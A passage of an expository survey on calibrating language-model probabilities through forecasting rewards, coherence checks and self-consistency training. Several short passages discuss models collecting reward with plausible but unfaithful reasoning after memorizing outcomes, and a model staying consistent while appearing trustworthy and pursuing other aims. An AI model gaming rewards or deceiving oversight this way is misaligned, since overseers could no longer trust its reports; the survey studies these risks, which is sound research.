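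The Brier-type reward had a different fault. If the model states confidence q in an answer that has chance p of being right, its average reward is p² − (q − p)². An honest model states q = p and averages p², so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 on average. Writing "Unknown" with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model gains almost nothing from such a guess, and it does worse than "Unknown" if q exceeds 2p, as when it states 25% confidence in the 10% guess. After training on this reward, the model answered "Unknown" with near-zero confidence in about 40% of samples.

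Adding the accuracy term raises the average reward for the same guess from 0.01 to 0.11, and guessing now has a positive average reward unless the stated confidence, q, is above 43%. The extra term does not depend on q, so stating the true probability is still the best policy. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, accuracy improved, and the Brier-type score was no worse.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the use. "Unknown" is an honest reply to a very hard question, but naming a candidate answer with an honest 10% probability gives the reader more information. A model that never guesses also cannot learn which guesses are good.

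In one of the paper's examples, the model learns to hedge. Asked which country would face a new 25% US tariff by the end of July 2025, the model answered South Korea with 85% confidence before training. Midway through training, it gave the same answer with 60% confidence. At the last checkpoint shown, it answered China with 30% confidence. The right answer was India, so the model was wrong every time, but its penalty fell from 0.72 to 0.09.

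For the final test, Chandak and colleagues wrote 302 questions from five news outlets that had supplied none of the training data. OpenForecaster answered 33% correctly. Most answers are names or places, so blind guessing would score close to zero. It had a better Brier-type score than GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model about fifteen times its size, but several larger models were more accurate. On 207 *Guardian* questions, which the researchers had used to choose among designs, training raised accuracy from about 36% to 43%. Sports questions showed no gain.

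### What one outcome can teach

An arithmetic problem has the same answer every time, but an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten, and the forecaster sees only one result.

Training on outcomes can teach calibration, but it takes many outcomes. Suppose a type of event happens 70% of the time, and one model correctly assigns it a probability of 70% while another assigns 80%. The overconfident model gets the better Brier score whenever the event happens, which is on about seven questions in ten. The calibrated model has the better expected score only because its advantage is much larger on the other three. That expected advantage is 0.01 per question, while the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.09. It therefore takes about 340 questions for the calibrated model's expected total advantage to reach twice the standard deviation of the total.

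It also needs a reward that reflects the size of the errors. In an early attempt, *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger, 2025) used questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where traders buy contracts on future events and the price of a contract serves as the crowd's probability. A model wrote two forecasts for each of 9,427 questions, and the researchers trained it to prefer the one closer to the outcome. The Brier score of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model improved from 0.212 to 0.197. A control model trained on shuffled outcomes stayed at 0.212, so the improvement came from the outcomes and not from reading more news.

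But a ranking discards the size of the error. If an event has a 70% chance, the higher of two forecasts wins the comparison 70% of the time, whether the pair is 60% and 65% or 90% and 95%, so the ranking gives the model no incentive to stop at 70%. Consistent with this, the share of very good forecasts (Brier score below 0.05) rose from 23% to 33%, and the share of very bad ones (above 0.5) rose from 7.5% to 8.5%.

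The same group then used the Brier score itself as the reward. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained the DeepSeek model on 10,000 Polymarket questions and about 100,000 generated ones, with news headlines from before each forecast date. The standard version of the training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), unexpectedly led to many extreme forecasts. It collects several forecasts on one question, subtracts their average reward from each forecast's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. A model trained this way put 39% of its forecasts within ten points of 0% or 100%, many of them exactly at those limits. Without the division, the figure was 8%, but the model began to produce some gibberish, which the researchers had to penalize separately.

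Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, worked out why the division matters. With large groups, training no longer aims at the true probability of each outcome. It aims at numbers proportional to

(true probability of the outcome) ÷ (spread of the group's rewards if that outcome occurs),

leaving aside a small constant. Take an event with an 80% chance and a group of forecasts bunched around 80%. Near that point, the penalty q² for a failed prediction changes four times as fast as the penalty (1 − q)² for a successful one, so the spread is four times as large if the event does not happen. The two outcomes then have weights of 0.8 and 0.2/4 = 0.05, and training pulls the forecast toward 0.8/0.85, or 94%. Once the forecasts reach 94%, the same calculation gives a target of 98%, and so on up to 100%.

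The reward is strictly proper throughout, but a routine division in the optimizer undoes that property. When Ye and colleagues left out the division, the model's probabilities improved, and how often its top choice was right did not change significantly. OpenForecaster and *Future-as-Label* also leave it out.

*Future-as-Label* uses the logarithmic score. The previous section showed that this score can reward deliberately wrong answers. That cannot happen here, because someone else names the event and the model only states its probability. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 generated yes-or-no questions and tested it on questions that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting website. The table shows these results beside those from Polymarket. A forecast of 50% on every question would give a Brier score of 0.25.

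| Test | Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,265 Polymarket questions | DeepSeek 14B, untrained | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| 1,265 Polymarket questions | DeepSeek 14B, trained, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| 1,265 Polymarket questions | OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| 1,265 Polymarket questions | Market price | 0.151 | 0.043 |
| 293 Metaculus questions | Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 |
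| 293 Metaculus questions | Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| 293 Metaculus questions | Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 |

Combining seven forecasts helps a little but does not explain the Polymarket gain, since a single forecast from a model trained with the modified GRPO scored 0.192. On Metaculus, combining seven forecasts from the untrained Qwen3-32B only lowered its score to 0.239. In both studies, a fairly small model outperformed a stronger one after training on outcomes. The smaller model's calibration error fell by about 30% on Polymarket and by about half on Metaculus. The market still performed much better than the trained model.

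### Forecasters that do their own research

These models forecast from news that someone else had selected. A deployed forecaster has to find its own evidence, and two 2026 studies include this search in training.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a 35-billion-parameter model search the web, open pages and fetch financial data before giving a probability. They trained it on 2,113 Polymarket questions with uncertain outcomes, as indicated by market prices between 10% and 90%. A three-layer filter blocked pages from after the forecast date. On 265 later questions, training lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.185 to 0.128. The model also learned to search less, going from 3.8 searches per question to 2.25.

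In the paper's headline result, the trained model beat every leading model in the comparison, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (lower is better). But none of the models did better on these questions than a forecaster who says 50% every time, who would score 0.25. Better calibration had made the trained model's forecasts less misleading, but they were still not informative. The market price scored 0.189 on the same questions.

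When Afifi and colleagues showed the models the market price, all of the models' scores moved close to the crowd's, and none reliably beat it. They withheld the price during training because a model that copies it is not learning to forecast.

Ye and colleagues had GLM-4.5-Air forecast each event on several dates before it resolved, with a new search each time. One outcome can then be used to score several forecasts, some made with much less information than others. The training set had 3,965 forecasts of 1,028 events. Their Brier score adds up the errors over every possible answer, so it runs from 0 (best) to 2. Giving equal probability to every option scored 0.771. Training lowered the model's score from 0.731 to 0.626. Training on several dates per event improved the score more than training on one date did, by 0.017 for forecasts made in the last three days and by 0.072 for those made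 more than two weeks ahead.

They also tested how much of the improvement came from finding better evidence and how much from drawing better probabilities from it. They gave the same readers the articles found by the trained and untrained models, and the trained model's articles improved the readers' scores by 0.011 to 0.016. When both models were given identical articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better. Most of the improvement was therefore in turning evidence into probabilities, which matters most for honest uncertainty.

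Even within forecasting, the benefit of such training can disappear when the model gets its evidence differently. Ye and colleagues applied OpenForecaster's training to GLM-4.5-Air and then let the model search for itself. Its score worsened from 0.731 to 0.765. The model had learned to forecast from passages supplied to it, and it now made 8 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12 for the model without this training. On a second benchmark, the same training improved the score from 0.612 to 0.583.

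### AI forecasters and human experts in late 2026

The strongest AI forecasters are now about as good as the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. The usual human standard is the superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. ForecastBench uses questions that are still open, so nobody can leak the answers. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets.

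The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that improving machines are being compared with a fixed human baseline, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the matter. The market questions also call for caution, because forecasters receive the current market price with them. By Dominus's count in *The Copier Line* (2026), none of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026, including the superforecasters, reliably beat that price.

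Metaculus runs a contest with fresh human forecasts, which answers Good Judgment's objection. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question that season, a difference that is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). People still took the top four individual places. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was in first place in Metaculus's open summer 2026 competition on August 20.

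These standings show how well machines can forecast, but training on outcomes may not be the reason for their performance. Cassi's system, for example, combines forecasts from several models with an elaborate search process.

### Leaks from the future

An AI system can look like a good forecaster because it has seen the answer. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish answers leaked in the model's training text from answers leaked in the material it receives with the question. Either kind of leak is worse for calibration than for a simple comparison of accuracy, because a model that trains on leaked answers is rewarded for high confidence and will presumably stay that confident when the leaks stop.

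Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that search results can reveal information about later events even when they are restricted by date. One search returned an article on how the Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of what happened on January 6, 2021. Even if the article was written before then, its place in the results reflected that day's events.

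The choice of questions can also leak information about the answers. Suppose a company shuts down in 2024. Early that year, a forecaster could reasonably have been asked about its 2025 results. But someone who writes questions from 2025 news will find few articles about the company and write few questions about it, so the existence of a question suggests that the company survived. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which every possible outcome could be confirmed by the time of the test. For their Polymarket test, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues similarly kept only questions that had been due to close by the time they assembled the data, because a question such as "Will X happen before 2030?" can resolve early as yes but not as no.

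OpenForecaster's questions are exposed to this kind of leak because a model wrote each one from an article that reports the answer. The question about the 25% tariff, for example, assumes that some country will face one, whereas a forecaster in June would first have had to ask whether there would be a tariff at all. The trained model therefore learns how confident to be about which of several things happened, given that one of them did. *Future-as-Label* uses questions written only from articles published before the forecast date, which makes such leaks less likely.

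### Good forecasts for bad reasons

The reward depends on the final probability and the outcome, so it reinforces any reasoning that comes before a good score, even if that reasoning is flawed. For example, OpenForecaster was asked who would give Harvard a week to hand over records on its exchange visitor program in July 2025. Before training, the model answered Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, with 95% confidence. Late in training, it answered Marco Rubio with 70% confidence, which was correct and scored 0.91 on the Brier-type measure. But its reasoning included the false claim that Rubio had been secretary of state in 2024, when he actually took office in January 2025. The model also used a hint in the question's background, which mentioned that secretaries of state issue such directives. On a training question, that score would reinforce the false claim and the use of the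 hint along with the correct answer.

Training on the same questions repeatedly adds to the danger. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained their model on each question only once, in date order, because on a second pass it had in effect learned how events turned out. A model that has memorized the result can write a plausible argument for it and collect the reward without forecasting anything. Chandak and colleagues went through their questions five times and still saw gains on later events, so repetition does not always do damage, but only a test on later events can reveal whether it has. Reading the model's arguments is a poor substitute for that test. Xu and colleagues point out that a coherent argument may not reflect how the model reached its conclusion, and that this is particularly hard to detect in forecasting, where nobody knows the right answer at the time.

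### How far ahead, and about what?

Training on past events avoids the wait for outcomes but limits how far ahead the forecasts can reach. The outcome and most of the forecast period must fall after the model's data cutoff, or the model will have already learned part of what happened. If a model's data end in January and its developers train it in July, the longest forecast that avoids this problem covers six months. A ten-year forecast would require either a model whose data ended ten years ago or waiting ten years for the outcome. The horizons used in practice are even shorter, ranging from days to several weeks in *Future-as-Label* and from 7 to 90 days in *Do Your Own Research*.

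Forecasting skill also seems to decline for later events. OpenForecaster's accuracy fell gradually from questions that resolved in May 2025 to those that resolved in August. The more likely cause is that the model's own knowledge was getting older, since the news it received always stopped one month before a question resolved, but the questions may also have become harder. For events as late as 2028, Chandak and colleagues could check only whether the model's probabilities were consistent with one another.

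Future events provide usable training answers for only some questions. Chandak and colleagues kept 7% of the questions they generated, and 65% of the answers in their data are names of people or places. *Future-as-Label* discards any event that its resolver, a separate language model, cannot settle with high confidence. This filtering is sensible because wrong labels would corrupt the training, but it also removes questions with messy or disputed outcomes. A model that is well calibrated on clean questions may be badly calibrated on these. Because the discarded questions have no agreed answers, nobody can measure the difference.

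Some questions about the future never resolve. If a government adopts a policy, nobody observes what would have happened without it. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as "if this party wins, will the market crash?", and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers there are now studying the problem with a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see both outcomes. Alexander also notes that both people and machines keep underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. One surprise at 5% proves little, but he describes a string of errors in the same direction, which is a failure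 of calibration.

Delayed resolution therefore helps with only one of the four kinds of uncheckable question, those about future outcomes, and only when they resolve clearly within months. It does not help with a question that would take too much work to settle, unless somebody happens to do the work. An overseer could instead ask whether a proof of some conjecture will appear by June. That question will resolve, but its answer depends on what mathematicians and their machines manage to do, and the conjecture could be true even if nobody proves it by then. The same substitution is possible for some questions beyond human competence, as when people let a chess position play out to see who wins, but it works only where the hidden answer has visible consequences. Where no fact settles a question, future events can show only how people will vote on it.

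For everything else, the overseer has to assume that honesty learned in forecasting carries over. Chandak and colleagues found that their training also improved calibration on three tests that don't involve forecasting, but those tests all had answer keys.

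## Does making probabilities consistent make them accurate?

An overseer can compare a model's answers with one another even when there is no outcome to check them against. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass the Senate this year and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that it won't. These add up to 110%, so the overseer can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing whether the bill will pass.

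### The laws of probability and the bets behind them

Probabilities are coherent if they obey the laws of probability across related questions. These four laws come up most often in tests of language models:

- Negation: the probabilities of a claim and of its opposite add up to 100%.
- Paraphrase: two wordings of the same claim have the same probability.
- Conjunction: "A and B" cannot be more likely than A alone.
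- Conditionals: the probability of "A and B" is the probability of A times the probability of B if A happens. A model that gives the bill a 60% chance of passing, and a 50% chance of becoming law if it passes, has to give 30% to both happening.

The usual argument for these laws treats a probability as the price at which a forecaster should be willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if a claim is true. A forecaster who gives the bill a 60% chance of passing should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket on its passing. If she also gives it a 50% chance of not passing, she should be willing to pay 50 cents for a ticket on that. A bettor who sells her both tickets collects $1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the bettor owes her $1 and keeps 10 cents whatever the Senate does. If her probabilities added up to only 90%, the bettor would profit by buying both tickets from her instead.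 Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and nobody can make one against coherent probabilities.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turned this argument into a test. They asked language models for the probabilities of events in stock-market data and computed the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee, which can be done without knowing the outcomes. They found substantial incoherence, and adding irrelevant details to the questions could increase it tenfold.

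Incoherence also worsens a forecaster's score. Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 60% chance of passing and a 50% chance of failing. The total Brier loss is 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41 if the bill passes and 0.6² + 0.5² = 0.61 if it fails. Forecasts of 55% and 45% do better in both cases, with losses of 0.405 and 0.605. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a better total score however the events turn out. It also proves that no other forecasts beat a coherent set in every outcome.

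### Finding mistakes without an answer key

Fluri and colleagues used this idea to look for errors in models whose answers people could not check. They chose groups of questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, even if nobody knows the answers. If a model's answers break that relation, at least one of them is wrong, although the test doesn't show which.

Their chess tests show that even a superhuman system can be inconsistent. Leela Chess Zero rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). On a board without pawns, rotating or mirroring the position cannot change who is winning, but Leela's rating changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions. In one position from a master-level game, its estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to 0% after Black played the move Leela had recommended. Letting Leela search eight times as many continuations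 cut the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that evolved positions to produce inconsistencies found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling.

For forecasting, Fluri and colleagues assembled 380 questions, most from an existing dataset, and asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for predictions. Besides negation and paraphrase, they tested quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the number of people who will have climbed Mount Everest by a given year. They also tested Bayes' rule, which requires that p(A if B) × p(B) = p(B if A) × p(A). The table shows how often each model broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For negation, this means that the probabilities of an event happening and not happening added up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

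| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to answer the opposite question too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| One-way trends | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

GPT-4 was more consistent than GPT-3.5, but much less so on Bayes' rule than on the simpler checks. The last column, which matters most for training, shows the results when GPT-4 was told to work out the opposite question and answer both. This nearly eliminated its negation failures but did not help with the other rules. GPT-4 failed five more paraphrase checks and five more Bayes' rule checks than it did without the instruction, which could be chance. An overseer who trains a model to pass one check cannot assume it will become consistent in general.

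These checks can only find errors. As Fluri and colleagues acknowledge, a model that passes them all may still be wrong.

### Do consistent forecasters forecast better?

Even so, consistency would be a useful stand-in for accuracy if the two usually went together. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measured both in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles, all of which had since resolved. From these they built groups of related questions, such as "Will A happen?" and "Will A and B both happen?", and put each question to the forecaster separately. The forecasters included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini.

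Their arbitrage metric builds on the betting argument. It treats the forecasts as prices in an automated market, where a bettor can move a price and earns the logarithm of the new price divided by the old one if the event happens. If it doesn't happen, the same formula applies to the price of its not happening. The metric is the largest profit that the bettor can guarantee. For a forecast p on a claim and q on its negation, this is

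V = −2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ).

Forecasts of 60% and 50% give V ≈ 0.010. The bettor earns this by moving the prices to about 55% and 45%. The profit is smaller than the 10 cents in the earlier example because prices move against the bettor during the trade. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when V is at least 0.01. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also have a sum ten points away from 100%, but they give V ≈ 0.057. The larger value is reasonable because an 89% forecast leaves an 11% chance for the opposite outcome, which is eleven times the 1% forecast.

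The frequentist metric allows for random variation. It compares the model with a forecaster who runs many simulations of the future and reports how often each event occurs. Her forecasts would be slightly inconsistent by chance. The metric measures how many standard deviations the model's forecasts lie from what consistent simulations would give, adjusted so that the number of simulations doesn't matter.

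The table shows, for each of the ten checks, the correlation across forecasters between violations on the arbitrage metric and the Brier score. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

| Check | What coherence requires | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | p(A) + p(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | p(A) = p(A in other words) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
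| Consequence | p(A) ≤ p(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | p(A and B) is no more than p(A) or p(B), and at least p(A) + p(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | p(A or B) is no less than p(A) or p(B), and at most p(A) + p(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And-or | p(A) + p(B) = p(A or B) + p(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | p(A) × p(B if A) = p(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
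| Double conditional | p(A) × p(B if A) × p(C if A and B) = p(A and B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | p(A) = p(A if B) × p(B) + p(A if not B) × p(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two conditional checks tracked accuracy well on both sets of questions. On the news questions, however, forecasters who were more consistent on the negation check were somewhat less accurate. On the frequentist metric, the combined correlations were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66.

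Some of this correlation arises because better models do better on most tests. To check this, Paleka and colleagues used the models' error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam unrelated to forecasting. These correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The combined arbitrage metric was only slightly more informative than MMLU, although the frequentist metric's advantage was clearer. The number of forecasters was also small, and a correlation across different models cannot show how making a particular model more consistent would affect its accuracy.

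### Correcting the forecasts

Paleka and colleagues also tried this with their ArbitrageForecaster, which takes a question, generates related ones and asks GPT-4o-mini for a forecast on each. It replaces these forecasts with the bettor's corrected prices and returns the corrected forecast for the original question. They repeated the correction up to four times and tried it with the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks.

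The corrected forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but neither their consistency on other checks nor their Brier scores reliably improved. Even on the same check, the correction did not guarantee consistency. If a model gives 50%, 60% and 70% to three successive rewordings of a question, averaging each forecast with the next turns the first two into 55% and 65%, which still disagree.

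This is consistent with the proof that some coherent forecast always scores better, because the proof concerns the total score on all the related questions. Someone who wants to know whether the bill will pass sees only one of the two forecasts. If it does pass, the original 60% was better than the corrected 55%. The guaranteed gain is also tiny. If the bill's real chance is 20%, misstating the two probabilities adds 0.25 to the average penalty before the correction and 0.245 after it, so the contradiction was a small part of the error.

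A correction can improve accuracy more if it uses new information. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found that simply moving forecasts to consistent values can reduce accuracy. They instead fine-tuned a second model to reconcile related forecasts using the reasoning behind each one. On ForecastBench, this improved the Brier score of a forecaster based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 by 9.3% and reduced inconsistency by 82 to 90%. The reasoning can help because it may reveal the less accurate of two conflicting forecasts, which the laws of probability alone cannot do.

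Training for accuracy improves consistency only unevenly. Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster on news outcomes, which made it more accurate on questions that resolved within months. They also ran the ten checks before and after training, on questions that resolve as late as 2028. The main text of their paper gives an improvement of 44% on the arbitrage metric and 19% on the frequentist one, but the detailed results in its appendix give only 15% and 4%, which match the averages of the ten individual checks. Violations of the "and" rule fell by 75% on the arbitrage metric, but violations of the negation rule, one of the simplest laws of probability, rose by 46%.

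### Predictable changes of mind

Coherence also applies to how beliefs change over time. Suppose a forecaster gives the bill a 60% chance and is about to read a new report on the vote. The report may raise her estimate to 90% or lower it to 30%. But if she expects her estimate to average 75% after reading it, she should already say 75%. Beliefs have the martingale property when the expected next value equals the current one. An overseer can test for this property without knowing any answers.

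He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied this test to language models as they reasoned. They used forecasting questions, arguments from a web forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions on whether to accept scientific papers. A second model, GPT-4o, read each stage of the reasoning and rated how strongly it favored the claim, from 0 to 1. He and colleagues then fitted the line

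change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant.

If the changes are unpredictable, M is zero. If M is positive, the model tends to move further toward whatever it already favored, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. When M is 0.10, a model that starts at 80% moves up an average of 6 percentage points more per step than one that starts at 20%.

M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. It averaged 0.04 for forecasting, 0.09 for paper reviews and 0.10 for the forum arguments, so entrenchment was worst where there was no right answer to check against. Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall. When two copies of a model debated each other, none of the 18 forecasting scores differed significantly from zero, but those estimates were noisier.

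Random errors in the ratings probably did not produce these results. If a starting belief is rated too high by chance, the next rating will tend to be lower, which lowers M. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the same test to AI agents in biochemical tasks and corrects for such errors by using the belief from the previous step.

A positive M could also be harmless, because a model that starts out too cautious should become more confident as it works through the evidence. On the forecasting questions, though, larger values of M went with worse Brier scores, which suggests that the added confidence was mostly unjustified. He et al. did not find this link for paper reviews, and they could not test for it in the forum arguments, where accuracy could not be measured.

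A model can also pass the test by never changing its answer. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale property to a model's successive answers to the same question. If the answers have this property, their probabilities settle on stable values. The paper treats these values as the model's final belief, which can still be false.

### Consistent and wrong

The basic objection to relying on consistency is that consistent probabilities can still be wrong. A forecaster could settle on one detailed story about the future, giving 100% to whatever happens in it and 0% to everything else. Her probabilities would obey all ten laws because they describe a possible world, and no bettor could make a Dutch book against her. But if every part of the story that anyone asks about is false, all her answers will be wrong.

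Less extreme forecasters can also pass. Paleka and colleagues point out that giving 50% to every question satisfies the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. They expect that passing many different checks at once would be hard without a consistent picture of the world. That may be true, but the picture could still be wrong. The earlier model gave 70% to each of its answers to 1,000 unsolved questions. If the questions are unrelated, the model can make all its probabilities coherent by giving 49% to any two answers both being true, 34% to any three, and so on. Those probabilities would be coherent whether 700 of the answers were true or only 300.

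If a model's probabilities are coherent, its probabilities for checkable questions can limit its probabilities for uncheckable ones. Suppose a theory implies a certain experimental result, and the model's well-calibrated probability for that result is 30%. Its probability for the theory can then be at most 30%, but any value from 0 to 30% would be coherent.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, offer a partial reply. They study how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not had time to prove, such as a claim that a very late digit of π is a 7. Their method works like a market:

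1. Each day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for each statement. The price is its probability.
2. A slow process proves theorems one after another. A ticket on a statement pays $1 once the process has proved it.
3. Traders buy and sell tickets at the reasoner's prices, using any strategy that a computer can carry out efficiently.
4. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

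Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this standard. The standard requires more than coherence on any one day, because traders can also profit from errors that later proofs reveal. If a program keeps pricing "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader can buy a ticket every day and gain 50 cents on each once the statement is proved. Traders can profit from miscalibration too. If only 60% of the statements priced at 80 cents turn out to be true, a trader can sell tickets on all of them and gain an average of 20 cents each.

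A logical inductor therefore becomes calibrated. Among the statements to which it gives a probability near 80%, the share that are true approaches 80%, as long as that share converges. It also learns to give about 10% to "this digit is a 7" for digits that are too hard to compute, and it can do so before anyone has worked out those digits.

But Garrabrant and colleagues prove calibration only for statements that the axioms eventually prove or refute. The standard axioms of set theory can do neither for the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. If the reasoner priced the hypothesis at 20 cents and its negation at 30 cents, a trader could buy both for 50 cents and hold a pair worth $1, since one of the two must be true. Any two prices that add up to $1 would prevent this, whether 20 and 80 cents or 70 and 30. Payouts normally show which prices were right, but a bet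 on such a statement never pays out. The theory still guarantees coherence and keeps the price away from 0 and $1, but it does not determine which price is right.

Even for statements that get an answer, the guarantee holds only in the long run, and there is no useful limit on how long that takes. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical.

### Training for consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, nevertheless urge developers to optimize language models for self-consistency. Ordinary training scores each response separately. They propose a function that scores a group of related responses, for example 0 if they agree and −1 if they don't. Training would then maximize

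usual objective + λ × average consistency score,

where λ sets how much consistency counts. One of their examples is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. Any single flattering answer may look reasonable, and the problem appears only when the same question gets different answers from users with different opinions. The proposal covers many existing methods, including some that use a model's agreement with itself to produce training labels. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes something similar for probabilities, a training penalty that grows with the degree of incoherence and needs no correct answers.

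Pres and colleagues argue that it is often easier to state how two answers should relate than to state the right answer. They note that a model might score well on consistency in useless ways, such as by becoming so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict, so they recommend keeping the usual training objective alongside the consistency objective or limiting how far the model can drift from its earlier behavior.

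Consistency training can also strengthen bad behavior. Pres and colleagues cite experiments in which it made models more sycophantic. They also consider a model that becomes consistent by always appearing trustworthy while pursuing other aims. They reply that deception becomes harder to sustain as the checks cover more situations, and that a model trained to describe itself accurately might report its intentions. Both replies are weak if the deceptive answers are consistent.

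For calibration, the proposal by Pres and colleagues still depends on an answer key. They treat calibration as consistency between a model's stated confidence and its success rate over repeated attempts at the same question. Comparing the two requires knowing which attempts succeeded, and they note that the model cannot determine this without an external source of ground truth. The existing method they cite for this case is RLCR, whose developers, Damani and Puri, also co-wrote the paper.

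## Can a model's agreement with itself replace an answer key?

If a model tries the same mathematics problem 32 times, its correct attempts all end in the same number, while its mistakes often end in different ones. The most common answer is therefore right more often than a single attempt. The consistency checks in the previous section could detect errors but not identify which answer was wrong. The methods in this section use a model's agreement with itself to pick the answer that training treats as correct.

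### Rewarding the most common answer

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, built a training loop around this idea:

1. The model answers 16 problems, 32 times each.
2. For each problem, the most common final answer becomes the label.
3. Every attempt that ends in this answer earns a reward of 1, and every other attempt earns 0.
4. A reinforcement learning update makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The updated model then casts the votes in the next round.

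This is correctness-only training (RLVR) with the vote in place of the answer key. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of competition problems and tested it on others. At its best, the trained model was about twice as accurate as the untrained one. On two of the training sets, it matched a model trained on the correct answers. On DAPO, the hardest set, it reached about 75% of that model's final accuracy.

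### What voting does to confidence

Suppose eight of ten samples give the same wrong answer. Those eight earn the reward, and the other two earn nothing even if one of them is right. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this leads. The usual training objective is the average reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the current model. If the majority answer now has probability p, the policy that maximizes this objective gives it

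p′ = p·e^(1/β) ÷ (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

which multiplies its odds by e^(1/β). A real training step moves only part of the way. If each step doubles the odds, an answer that starts at 80%, or 4 to 1, reaches 128 to 1 after five steps, which is above 99%. He, Zuo and colleagues prove that the probability converges to 100% as long as the majority answer stays the same and every step makes it more likely. Whether the answer is right plays no part in the proof.

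This can raise accuracy and ruin calibration at the same time. Take a model whose vote shares are perfectly calibrated. On half the questions, 90% of its samples agree and the majority is right 90% of the time. On the other half, both figures are 60%. Now let training push every majority to 100% without changing which answer wins:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single sample | 59% to 67% | 75% |
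| Accuracy of the majority answer | 75% | 75% |
| ECE, with vote share as confidence | 0 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.25 |

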